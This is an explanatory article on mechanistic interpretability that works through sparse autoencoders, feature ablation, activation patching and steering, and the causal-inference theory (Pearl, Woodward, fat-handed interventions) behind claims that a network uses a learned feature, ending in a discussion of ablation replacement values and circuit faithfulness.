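# What Removing a Learned Feature Shows About How a Neural Network Works

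## Learned features and how they are removed

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs in terms of the quantities it computes along the way. Because training produces these computations and nobody writes them by hand, researchers have to work them out by experiment. Removal is one of the most common experiments. A researcher finds a pattern in the network's internal numbers that seems to represent something, such as plural nouns or eyes, deletes the pattern while the network runs, and compares the output with that of an untouched run. Whether a difference between the outputs shows that the network uses the pattern, and uses it for the purpose its label suggests, depends a good deal on exactly what the researcher deleted and how.

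### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in layers. A transformer, the design behind today's language models and many image models, first splits the input into tokens, which are pieces of words for text and small square patches for an image. At every layer it holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the activation, or state, at that layer and position. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) uses the image encoder DINOv2, which turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into 257 such vectors, one for each patch and one for the whole image.

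Each layer changes the states by addition. In a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes one layer in simplified form as

r_next(t) = r(t) + Attention(r)_t + MLP(r(t))

where r(t) is the state at position t. The attention step brings in information from other positions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the state at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. A vector that an early layer adds is still in the total many layers later unless something cancels it, and a researcher can take it out again by subtraction. Real transformers also rescale the state along the way, so the later layers do not respond to a subtraction in simple proportion.

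The obvious place to look for a concept is a single coordinate, or neuron. It usually disappoints. Zhao gives the example of one neuron that is active for the names of cities in some contexts and for dates or pieces of program code in others. The leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has coordinates, by giving them directions that overlap a little. Suppose a state is a sum of unit-length directions w_j, each scaled by an amount x_j. Projecting the state onto direction w_i then gives

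x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j

The first term is the wanted value, and the sum is interference from the other features. Interference stays small as long as few features are active together, so a layer can hold many more rare features than it has coordinates. Each coordinate is then shared by several features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the meaningful units are directions, someone has to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small model that researchers train on recorded states from one layer while the network itself stays fixed. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, an SAE takes a state h and computes

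z = f(h)

ĥ = b + Dz

The entries of z are the codes, one for each feature in the dictionary, and most of them are zero on any given token. The columns of D are the learned directions, b is a constant offset, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The error, e = h − ĥ, is the part of h that the reconstruction misses.

Each feature k has two vectors, an encoder row w_k and a decoder direction d_k, which is a column of D. In Li's SAEs, the code of feature k is max(0, w_k · (h − b) + β_k), up to a rescaling of h. The encoder row and the bias β_k determine when the feature is active and how strongly, and d_k is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. Two features can therefore add the same direction but be active on different parts of an image.

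Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following quantity small on average over the recorded states:

‖h − b − D f(h)‖² + λ Ω(z)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises codes that are not sparse. Ω is often the sum of the codes' sizes, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some SAEs instead keep a fixed number of codes on each input and set the rest to zero. Neither the network's output nor any human concept appears in this objective, so an SAE can reach a low loss by reconstructing the states accurately from a few codes, even if the later layers do not use its directions.

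Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model from the AI company Anthropic, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations. They also checked whether the features simply duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled from their smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

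*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) examined how a small language model handles subject-verb agreement. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained half. The comparison favors the SAEs because some of those nodes are whole error vectors, as Marks and colleagues point out. Lamsiyah and colleagues still list neurons among the alternative units for explaining a network's computation, and ask that any comparison establish what the SAE adds.

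A feature also depends partly on its SAE's training run. Li trained five SAEs on the same layer from different random seeds, paired their features by direction, removed each member of a pair separately, and compared the effects on the encoder's output. A pair passed if the two effects differed by no more than half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pairs passed when Li shuffled them. The phrase "the network's eye feature" therefore often refers to a feature of one particular SAE's dictionary.

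### One ablation, step by step

Ablating a feature means removing its contribution from a state and then running the rest of the network.

1. Run the network up to the chosen layer and record the state h at each token.
2. Encode it: z = f(h).
3. Copy z to z′ and change one entry, the code of the feature to remove, to a replacement value. The simplest choice is zero.
4. Decode only the difference and add it to the original state: h′ = h + D(z′ − z).
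5. Run the later layers on h′ and compare the output with that of the untouched run.

Only one code changes, and it becomes zero, so step 4 is equivalent to subtracting z_k d_k from the state. Everything else, including the error, stays the same. Li makes this subtraction at every token of an image and measures the change in every vector the encoder returns. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removes a whole set of features at once in the same way, and removes an equal number of random features as a control.

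The alternative is to give the later layers the edited reconstruction b + Dz′, which omits the error. For example, suppose a state has two coordinates, h = (3, 1), and the later layers only compute a score, h₁ + 2h₂. The score could represent how strongly a language model predicts "are" over "is" after "The teachers". The SAE has b = 0 and two active features: d₁ = (1, 0) with code 2, and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with code 1. Its reconstruction is (2.6, 0.8), so the error is (0.4, 0.2).

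| What the later layers receive | State | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original state | (3, 1) | 5.0 | none |
| Feature 2 removed, error kept | (2.4, 0.2) | 2.8 | −2.2 |
| Reconstruction, nothing removed | (2.6, 0.8) | 4.2 | −0.8 |
| Feature 2 removed, error dropped | (2, 0) | 2.0 | −3.0 |

Removing feature 2 lowers the score by 2.2. A researcher who also drops the error measures a decrease of 3.0, because dropping the error lowers the score by 0.8 by itself. In this example, dropping the error adds the same 0.8 to the measured effect of every feature in the dictionary, even one whose removal has no effect because its code is zero on this input. A null edit (z′ = z) shows the problem, because the error-preserving formula returns h exactly and the procedure that drops the error does not.

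Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use "splice cost" to mean the damage from swapping in the unedited reconstruction. They measure a feature's importance against the model with the SAE already in place, so both sides of the comparison include this damage. In the example this gives 4.2 − 2.0 = 2.2, which is correct only because the score is linear. Suppose the score were max(0, h₁ + 2h₂ − 3). Removing feature 2 with the error kept would lower it from 2 to 0, while removing it inside the spliced model would lower it from 1.2 to 0. Both measurements are correct, but the first is of the original network and the second is of the spliced one.

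In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the error made up 1% to 15% of the variance, and deleting the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. An SAE can miss a lot even when it explains a high share of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, and the SAEs left 33% of the variance outside it unexplained. Keeping the error term prevents only reconstruction damage, so the edited state h′ may still be one that the network never produces on ordinary inputs.

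### Patching and steering

Two other interventions use the same machinery. Activation patching needs a pair of inputs. Marks and colleagues give the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers", with the difference between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is" as the measure. A researcher runs the network on the first phrase, overwrites one internal value with the value it takes on the second, and records how far the measure moves:

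effect = m(x | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x)

Here m is the measure, x is the first phrase, a is the internal value and a_patch is its value on the second phrase. The symbol do(), from causal inference, means that the experimenter sets a directly. Zhao divides the effect by the gap between the two unpatched runs, so 1 means the patch closes the gap and 0 means it has no effect. The result can fall outside that range if the patch overshoots or moves m in the wrong direction.

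The value a can be a single code, part of a state or the entire state, and patching the entire state doesn't require an SAE. An ablation removes a contribution or fixes it at a reference value, while a patch inserts a value from another specific input. A patch can therefore raise a feature as well as lower it, and it tests whether the difference between two inputs passes through the patched location.

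In steering, the experimenter sets a code to a chosen value or adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the state. Templeton and colleagues, who kept the error term in place, fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest recorded value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering works even on inputs where the feature is inactive and subtracting its contribution would change nothing. The experimenter must also choose how strongly to steer. Interesting results typically required values outside the feature's natural range, and values around a hundred times the maximum produced nonsense. Li chose ablation because it has no strength to tune. Zhao treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary for a behaviour and steering as evidence that it is sufficient, in both cases only for the contexts tested.

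### Models that take images and text

A vision-language model (VLM) accepts both images and text, and two designs are common. The first uses separate encoders to turn an image and a text into vectors of the same length. Training on pairs of images and captions brings matching vectors close together in a shared embedding space. SigLIP, which Li also studied, has this design, though Li edited only its image encoder. The encoders interact only through the comparison of their final vectors, so removing a feature inside the image encoder can change how well the image and text vectors match, but not the text vector itself. In the second design, an image encoder produces patch vectors, a small adapter converts them to a language model's format, and the language model receives them as extra tokens alongside the words. Image and text tokens then pass through the same layers, attention can carry information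 between them, and a single SAE can encode both.

### Four claims about one feature

Templeton and colleagues studied at length a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on a misspelt variable name in a piece of Python code. This example can help distinguish four claims that are easy to confuse.

One claim is that the feature's activity predicts a concept, here the presence of a bug. This is a claim about correlation, which researchers can check on new inputs without changing the network. A stronger claim is that "errors in code" is the right description, rather than "typos" or "typos in Python". Templeton and colleagues tested these alternatives and found that the feature was active on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on misspellings in English prose. They did not claim that it covers every kind of error. Lamsiyah and colleagues call for this sort of test,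 with near misses and counterexamples, before anyone trusts a label.

A further, separate claim is that editing the feature changes the model's behaviour. With the feature fixed at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. With a large negative value, it gave the output that buggy code would have had without the bug. Such results can't be assumed from a good description of the feature, because in a separate evaluation of steering, Anthropic found some evidence that the contexts in which a feature is active do not always predict its effects.

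The last claim is that the unmodified network uses the feature when it processes code with a bug. Templeton and colleagues regard their steering results as compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses its features. The results are weaker evidence for this claim, because the edits held the feature's activation at values it does not reach on its own, in one case on code with no bug. They therefore show how the later layers respond to a state the experimenter created. Ablating the feature on inputs where it is naturally active gives stronger evidence. Even then, Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that a well-controlled effect supports a causal claim about the manipulation, and that explaining the unmodified computation takes further evidence. The following sections discuss the step from showing that editing a feature changes behaviour to showing that the unmodified network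 uses it.

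## What an intervention means inside a network

When researchers edit a feature, see the output change, and conclude that the network uses that feature, they are making a causal inference. Statisticians and philosophers have worked out in some detail the conditions an experiment must meet to support such an inference. Their definitions fit neural networks well in most respects, but a learned feature is not quite the kind of variable they were written for.

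A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each, which gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* writes such an equation as

X_i = F_i(Pa_i, U_i)

where Pa_i stands for the direct causes that the model includes and U_i for everything else that affects X_i. Each equation describes a separate mechanism, so it is possible to disrupt one and leave the others intact. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines an intervention in these terms. To intervene on X_i is to delete its equation, write X_i = x in its place and solve the remaining equations as they stand. He writes this as do(X_i = x), the same do() as in the formula for activation patching.

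Setting a variable differs from observing it. Atmospheric pressure affects both the reading of a barometer and the chance of a storm, so a low reading predicts a storm:

P(storm | reading = low) ≠ P(storm)

Someone who pushes the needle down by hand cuts the link between pressure and reading, and learns nothing about the weather:

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

### A network as a causal model

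A trained network is already a system of this kind. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write layer l as a^(l) = f^(l)(a^(l−1)), where a^(0) is the input. The input and the trained weights determine every activation, so there is no unknown U, and the researcher has every function as program code. If a language model picks its words at random, the random numbers are another outside factor, which the researcher can also fix. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that nobody can measure and manipulate the weather, a brain or an economy with anything like this precision.

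Inside a network, do(h := h̃) means replacing the computed state h at the chosen place with h̃ and leaving every later function unchanged. Joshi and colleagues warn that such an edit also changes how the rest of the network processes the edited variable. This is compatible with the definition because the later functions are nonlinear. Even though they stay the same, a different state can switch a later unit on or off, which changes how that unit responds to its other inputs.

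The input is a common cause of nearly everything in the network. A feature that is active on faces will correlate with the output "person" even if no later layer depends on it, because the same pixels also affect the output in other ways. Overwriting the feature's activation removes this confounding. The researcher can also run the same input with and without the edit, which is a better design than a clinical trial allows. Every activation computed before the edit is identical in the two runs, so any difference in the output is an effect of the edit.

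That guarantee covers the edit as a whole, but it doesn't establish which part of the change to h mattered, which path its effect took to the output, or whether the result holds on other inputs. *Causal Abstraction* represents an ablation study by a causal model with only three variables: an input, an output, and an on-off variable for whatever the researcher ablated. A change in the output shows that the on-off variable matters, but not what the ablated part computes.

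### A feature is not a node

So far the intervention has been on the state h. Claims about features concern a code z_k, which appears in none of the network's equations. The SAE computes z = f(h) separately, and no causal arrow runs from z_k to the output, so do(z_k := 0), taken literally, would not change the output. The researcher has to translate it into an edit of h, usually h′ = h − z_k d_k.

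Geiger and colleagues point out that standard interventions replace a variable's whole mechanism, so they cannot isolate a quantity that is spread over overlapping sets of neurons. They therefore define a more general operation, which takes the old mechanism and returns a modified one. Feature ablation is an operation of this kind, because it computes h as before and then subtracts one component. Some families of these operations behave exactly like ordinary interventions once the model is rewritten in new variables. Rotating the coordinates is the simplest case, because the rotated state has as many coordinates as the original and a researcher can set any one of them without changing the rest.

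An SAE's dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning that it has more features than the state has coordinates, and its codes constrain one another. The two-coordinate example from the discussion of ablation shows this once it has an encoder and a third feature. The state is again h = (3, 1), and the codes are

z₁ = max(0, h₁ − 1), with direction d₁ = (1, 0)

z₂ = max(0, 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ − 1.6), with direction d₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

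z₃ = max(0, 0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂ − 1), with direction d₃ = (0.6, −0.8)

| | State | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Intended result of removing feature 2 | no such state | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited state, encoded again | (2.4, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0 | 0.28 |

Subtracting feature 2 lowers the code of feature 1 and makes feature 3 active. No other edit would produce the intended codes either, because z₁ equals 2 only if h₁ = 3. In that case, z₂ is zero only if h₂ is at most −0.25, and z₃ is zero only if h₂ is at least 1.

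The same thing can happen in any overcomplete dictionary. Subtracting z_k d_k shifts the quantity inside the max() of code j by −z_k(w_j · d_k), where w_j is the encoder row of feature j. With n features and only m coordinates, these products cannot be nonzero for each feature with itself and zero for every pair of different features, because the n-by-n matrix of products has rank at most m and a matrix with that pattern would have rank n. How much this matters on a particular input is an empirical question. Most features are inactive, and many will stay below their thresholds after the edit. But in SAEs that keep a fixed number of codes, removing one active feature will normally make another active.

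The later layers never receive the SAE's codes, so a shift in the codes is not an error in the experiment, but it does affect how the researcher may describe the experiment. Although the edit removed only one term from a sum, the edited state differs from the original in more than one feature if the SAE's encoder determines which features a state has.

Setting z₂ to zero can also be translated into more than one edit of h. Suppose again that the later layers compute the score h₁ + 2h₂, which is 5 for the original state. Ablation lowers the score to 2.8. Lowering only h₁, to 1.33, or only h₂, to −0.25, also brings z₂ to zero, but the scores are then 3.33 and 2.5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some statisticians and epidemiologists regard causal claims about a cause as unclear when people could mean several things by manipulating it, with different results. Subtracting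 along d_k is a reasonable convention because d_k is what the feature adds to the reconstruction, but a claim about the effect should still name the edit as well as the feature.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

An edit can reach the output by more than one route. Let X be a feature's contribution to the residual stream, Z the output of a later MLP that responds to it, and Y the score:

Z = 2X

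Y = 3X − Z

X affects Y directly, because its contribution stays in the running total, and indirectly through Z. When X is 1, Z is 2 and Y is 1. We can measure the effect of setting X to zero in three ways.

- **Total effect.** Set X to 0 and recompute everything after it. Z becomes 0 and Y becomes 0, a change of −1.
- **Direct effect.** Set X to 0 but hold Z at 2, its value in the original run. Y becomes −2, a change of −3.
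- **Indirect effect.** Keep X at 1 but give Z the value it would have after the removal, which is 0. Y becomes 3, a change of +2.

Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the equations are linear. With nonlinear equations they may not. If Y were the product XZ, the total, direct and indirect effects would each be a fall from 2 to 0, so the direct and indirect effects would sum to twice the total. Transformers contain many such products, since attention multiplies vectors by weights that also depend on the state.

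If the second equation were Y = 3X − 1.5Z, the effects along the two routes would cancel, making the total effect zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a cancellation like this to distinguish two meanings of "cause". X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y. It is a direct cause if changing X changes Y while other interventions hold all other variables fixed. In this example, X is a direct cause of Y but not a total cause.

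An ordinary feature ablation recomputes everything after the edit, so it measures the feature's total effect. Testing whether the feature works through a particular later component requires intervening on that component too. Geneticists combine interventions in the same way. To test for a back-up gene, they can first make the suspected back-up inactive, keep it that way, and then vary the main gene.

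### Woodward's conditions

Pearl's do() sets a variable without saying how. The philosopher James Woodward also asks what the process that sets it must be like. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intervention I on X, for the purpose of finding out whether X causes Y, must meet four conditions:

- **M1:** I alone determines X, and X's usual causes no longer affect it.
- **M2:** I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
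- **M3:** Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X also causes I.
- **M4:** I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the route from I through X to Y.

The usual illustration of M2 is the placebo effect. If being given a pill makes patients recover, they will recover even if the drug in it does nothing.

Whole-state patching easily meets these conditions. The inserted state completely replaces the old one, and the patch affects the output only through that state. The researcher can apply the patch to any input, and it leaves the states at earlier layers and at other positions in the same layer unchanged. Feature ablation is harder to judge because X is now feature k, treated as a separate variable.

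Whether the edit meets M1 depends on whether one looks at feature k's term in the decoder's sum or at its code. The edit sets the term to zero whatever the input. But if the SAE encodes the edited state again, the code is z_k(1 − w_k · d_k), or zero if that is negative. With w_k · d_k = 0.7, 30% of the code remains. Steering by adding a fixed multiple of d_k does not meet M1 at all, because the code still varies with the input. This kind of steering is a "soft" intervention, like an experiment that gives people random amounts of money on top of their normal income. Soft interventions can also support causal conclusions, but they do not show what happens when the variable's usual causes stop affecting it.

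M2 rules out dropping the SAE's error term, because the resulting damage reaches the output by a route that bypasses X. M2 applies less clearly to overlap between features. In the example, removing feature 2 changes a later unit that depends only on h₁, because d₂ has a component of 0.6 along that coordinate. The network's equations do not determine whether this change counts as an effect of feature 2 or as a side effect on whatever else h₁ represents.

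M3 holds as long as the researcher runs every input both with and without the edit. It can fail when the researcher compares the edit's effects across different inputs. Suppose that ablating an eye feature has a large effect on portraits and almost none on landscapes. The edit subtracts z_k d_k, and the input determines z_k, so the edit was larger on the portraits, which also differ from landscapes in many other ways. Similarly, in the encyclopedia's barometer example, an experimenter who sets the needle according to the pressure will still find that the readings correlate with storms.

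Ablation does worst on M4. If the other features count as causes of the output, the edit should leave them unchanged, but in the example it moves z₁ from 2 to 1.4 and z₃ from 0 to 0.28. A better tool would not fix this, because no state in the example has z₂ at zero and the other codes unchanged. Woodward accepts interventions that nobody could carry out, such as changing the Moon's pull on the tides and nothing else, provided that we can work out from a well-founded theory what would follow. But he does not accept mathematically inconsistent interventions, such as setting z₂ alone to zero in the example.

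### Fat-handed interventions

Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it changes several variables at once. Their debate about these interventions began with biological mechanisms. Carl Craver proposed in 2007 that a part is relevant to what a whole does if ideal interventions on either one change the other. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) argued that ideal interventions on the whole do not exist. For example, touching a mimosa makes its leaves fold. The folding consists of changes in the plant's cells, including a release of potassium, so whatever causes the folding must also change the cells. If the relation between whole and part is not causal, the touch affects the cells by a route that does not go through the folding, which violates M2.

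Woodward had already amended his definition in 2011 to address a more general form of this problem. Under the amended definition, a route through the things that make up X no longer counts as a bypass. Baumgartner and Gebharter objected that this would make wholes and their parts causes of one another, which most philosophers of mechanism deny. Woodward's *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022) defends the basic idea. He rejects the demand that interventions on an upper-level variable leave its lower-level basis unchanged, because it would imply that upper-level variables never cause anything.

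A feature is related to the coordinates of the state much as the folding is to the cells, because a feature's code can't change unless some coordinate does. Every edit of a feature therefore also changes some coordinate, which makes the edit fat-handed with respect to the coordinates. Woodward's amendment seems right here, because it makes no sense to hold the coordinates fixed while changing a feature computed from them.

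The amendment does not help with the other features, which depend on the same coordinates. Every route from the edit to the output runs through h, and h underlies every code, so any change to h that moves z_k would count as an intervention on feature k. That includes all three edits that brought z₂ to zero and gave scores of 2.8, 3.33 and 2.5. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* similarly argues that in biology, fat-handed interventions do not determine which parts constitute the whole without further restrictions.

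Craver and two colleagues proposed another solution in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021). According to Baumgartner and Casini's *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025), the proposal treats the phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, and combines three experiments. The first is to inhibit the part while the input is present and check whether the output changes. The second is to stimulate the part and check whether the output occurs. The third is to supply the input and check whether the part becomes active. In a network, these correspond to ablation, steering and recording the code. The proposal also requires the activity in the interventions to overlap in size with the activity the input produces. Steering a feature at ten times its recorded maximum, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, would not meet that requirement.

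A part that passes all of these tests is relevant, but a relevant part may fail some of them. Either kidney can regulate the blood's concentration alone, so removing one doesn't change the concentration, although both are relevant. Baumgartner and Casini object that the proposal therefore gives no way to show that a part is irrelevant, and that it turns constitution into ordinary causation. The second objection matters less for networks, because the question there is already causal.

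### Three rungs, and two kinds of counterfactual

Pearl also ranks causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, where evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability, with refusal as their example. The first rung is association, which covers whether some activations predict that a language model will refuse a request. If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer. The second rung is intervention, which covers whether overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses. If it does, the edit affects refusal under the tested conditions, but the activations are not necessarily *the* refusal mechanism. The third rung is the counterfactual, which covers whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered when it should have refused.

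Joshi and colleagues also had language models classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The classification relied on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use loosely, so the figure measures wording more than mistakes. Joshi and colleagues attribute it to the field's immature terminology, not to unreliable findings.

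Joshi and colleagues' most debatable claim is that counterfactuals about a model's output are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Their argument rests on Pearl's three steps for answering a counterfactual question: inferring the unobserved factors behind the actual case (abduction), changing the variable (action), and computing the result with those factors held fixed (prediction). Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have written if its fifth layer had held the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in". According to Joshi and colleagues, patching in those activations performs the action but lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction need.

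For an edit of the network's own states, this is too pessimistic. Abduction is difficult in medicine because nobody can observe everything that made a patient recover. In a network the outside factors are the prompt and any random numbers, and the researcher has both. The structural model is the network's code. Prediction consists of running the later layers on the edited state, so a second run gives the exact answer for that prompt, up to rounding errors. Joshi and colleagues write the counterfactual behind a claim of necessity as

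y_{h_S←0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀)

where h_S is the part of the state in question and x₀ the particular input. A single ablation run computes the left-hand side. They list the question of when patching coincides with a true counterfactual as open. For a fully specified edit to a state, with the prompt and the random numbers held fixed, it does.

The claim is much stronger when the counterfactual concerns a concept. For example, a researcher might ask whether the model would have written "are" after "The teachers" if it had not represented the subject as plural. This question does not specify a state h̃, since it could mean subtracting one SAE feature, removing several, or inserting the state from "The teacher". The researcher can run each of these edits and get an exact answer, but the answers may differ. Further runs cannot show which edit corresponds to "not represented as plural", because that depends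 on how the concept maps onto the state.

Isolating a concept requires controlled supervision, meaning data in which the concept varies and other things do not. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, sentiment and topic always change together across a set of texts, so no method can recover the two separately without further assumptions. "The teacher" and "The teachers" differ almost only in grammatical number. A similarly close pair is harder to find for a photograph of a face. A version without eyes also loses the gaze and much of the expression, and perhaps no longer looks like a face, so the researcher has to decide which of these changes belong to the concept "eye".

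## What the removed feature is replaced with

Researchers can ablate a feature by setting its code to zero or to one of several other values, and the choice can change the size of the effect, even for the same feature on the same input. "Removing the feature" therefore describes several experiments, each with its own estimand, the quantity the researcher wants to measure.

### Five replacement values

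Let a(x) be the value of a component on input x, where the component can be a feature's code, a neuron or a layer's whole output. Let y(x) be the network's unmodified output, and let y(x; v) be its output when the researcher sets the component to v and recomputes everything after it. The effect of the ablation is y(x; v) − y(x), and the common methods differ only in their choice of v.

- Zero ablation: v = 0.
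- Mean ablation: v = E[a(X′)], the average over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation: v = a(X′), where X′ is an input drawn at random from the reference set.
- Counterfactual ablation: v = a(x_cf), where x_cf is an input that resembles x but lacks the property of interest. This is activation patching with removal as its purpose.
- Optimal ablation: v = a*, the constant that minimises E[L(y(X; v), y(X))], where L measures how far the edited output is from the original one.

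For an SAE feature with code z_k and decoder direction d_k, changing the code to v gives the edited state h′ = h + (v − z_k)d_k. Setting v to zero subtracts z_k d_k from h.

Suppose a component's output h is 12 when a concept is present and 10 when it is absent, and the two cases are equally common. The next layer computes max(0, h − 9), which is 3 with the concept and 1 without it.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Change when the concept is present | Change when it is absent |
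|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Mean | 11 | −1 | +1 |
| Counterfactual | 10 if present, 12 if absent | −2 | +2 |
| Resample | 10 or 12 at random | −1 on average | +1 on average |
| Optimal, for squared error | 11 | −1 | +1 |

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its mean over a reference set and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, so it measures what happens when the component contributes nothing. Most of what it removes here is the same on every input, so the output falls even when the concept is absent. Mean ablation keeps the mean and measures how much the output depends on the deviation.

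Counterfactual ablation is the only one of the five that directly compares the concept's presence with its absence, and its −2 is the full difference between the two outputs. Resample ablation measures the effect of giving the component a value unrelated to the current input. On an input with the concept, it changes the output by 0 half the time and by −2 the other half, so no single run shows the average of −1.

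The result also depends on how the researcher summarises the changes. Under mean ablation, the average change over both kinds of input is zero because the increase and decrease cancel, even though this component alone determines whether the output is 3 or 1. Averaging the squared changes avoids this problem and gives 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resample ablation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. They take a pair of inputs that differ in the property of interest, with m as the midpoint of the component's two values and Δ as the counterfactual value minus the original one:

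λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The original value is at λ = 1, the midpoint at λ = 0 and the counterfactual value at λ = −1. For an input with the concept in the example, λ = v − 11, so zero ablation is at λ = −11. Zero ablation moves the component from 12 to 0, six times as far as the absence of the concept would move it (from 12 to 10).

Mean ablation can also overshoot. Ahmad and colleagues studied individual neurons that four language models rely on to judge whether statements are true or false. Mean ablation was near the midpoint on average, but when a pair's two values were close together (small Δ), the magnitude of λ reached 5.1.

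### What each value leaves in place

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference set. The choice of reference set can therefore matter as much as the choice of method. Suppose a feature's code is 8 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Its mean over ordinary text is 0.008, so mean ablation is practically the same as zero ablation. If the researcher instead averages over tokens chosen because the feature is active on them, the mean is about 8, and mean ablation removes almost nothing.

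In counterfactual ablation, the inserted value can still carry information about x, because x_cf shares most of its content with x. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this a partial ablation. The other four methods are total ablations, because the value they insert is independent of the current input.

Even a total ablation removes only the component itself, and the rest of the state may contain the same information. Jiang (2026) tested this in *Refit the Probe* with probes, simple models that predict a property from a network's activations. After deleting the direction a probe had found, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case. A small effect from such an ablation therefore cannot show that the network does not need the information.

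### The case for an optimised constant

Li and Janson start by asking how well a model could perform a task without a given component. They argue that a replacement value can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information that the later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the later layers process the input as if it were a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred together in training.

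Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels. It relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. Without that component's information, the best it can do is give each label a probability of one half. The resulting loss is log 2, or about 0.69, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

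Replacing a feature with the constant that minimises average loss keeps spoofing as low as a total ablation can. Any total ablation inserts either one constant or a random mixture of constants, and the average loss of a mixture cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant. Li and Janson conclude that any extra loss from another total ablation is due to spoofing alone.

The best constant is often close to the mean. They are equal if L is squared error and the later layers respond linearly to the component, as they do between 10 and 12 in the example. They differ if the next layer instead computes max(0, h − 11), which is 1 with the concept and 0 without it. Inserting the mean, 11, always gives 0, so the average squared error is 0.5. Inserting 11.5 always gives 0.5 and halves the error. On an input with the concept, the measured effect is −1 with the mean and −0.5 with the optimised constant.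 In a real network no formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

One comparison of the methods used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and the indirect object identification task, in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.590 for zero ablation.

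These results make a good case for using optimal ablation to measure how much a task depends on a component's information. Describing the extra damage from zero ablation as "spoofing" is more debatable, because much of it may come from removing the component's constant part, which is deletion if the constant counts as part of what the component does. Optimal ablation also has a drawback for questions about mechanism, since it searches for the replacement value that does the least harm. Li and Janson acknowledge that this value may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. A large effect under optimal ablation is therefore hard to dismiss, but a small one shows only that the model can still perform the task with some constant in the component's place.

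### Scores for circuits

The choice of replacement matters more when researchers ablate many components together. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is thought to carry out a task. To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the network's performance remains, a score called faithfulness.

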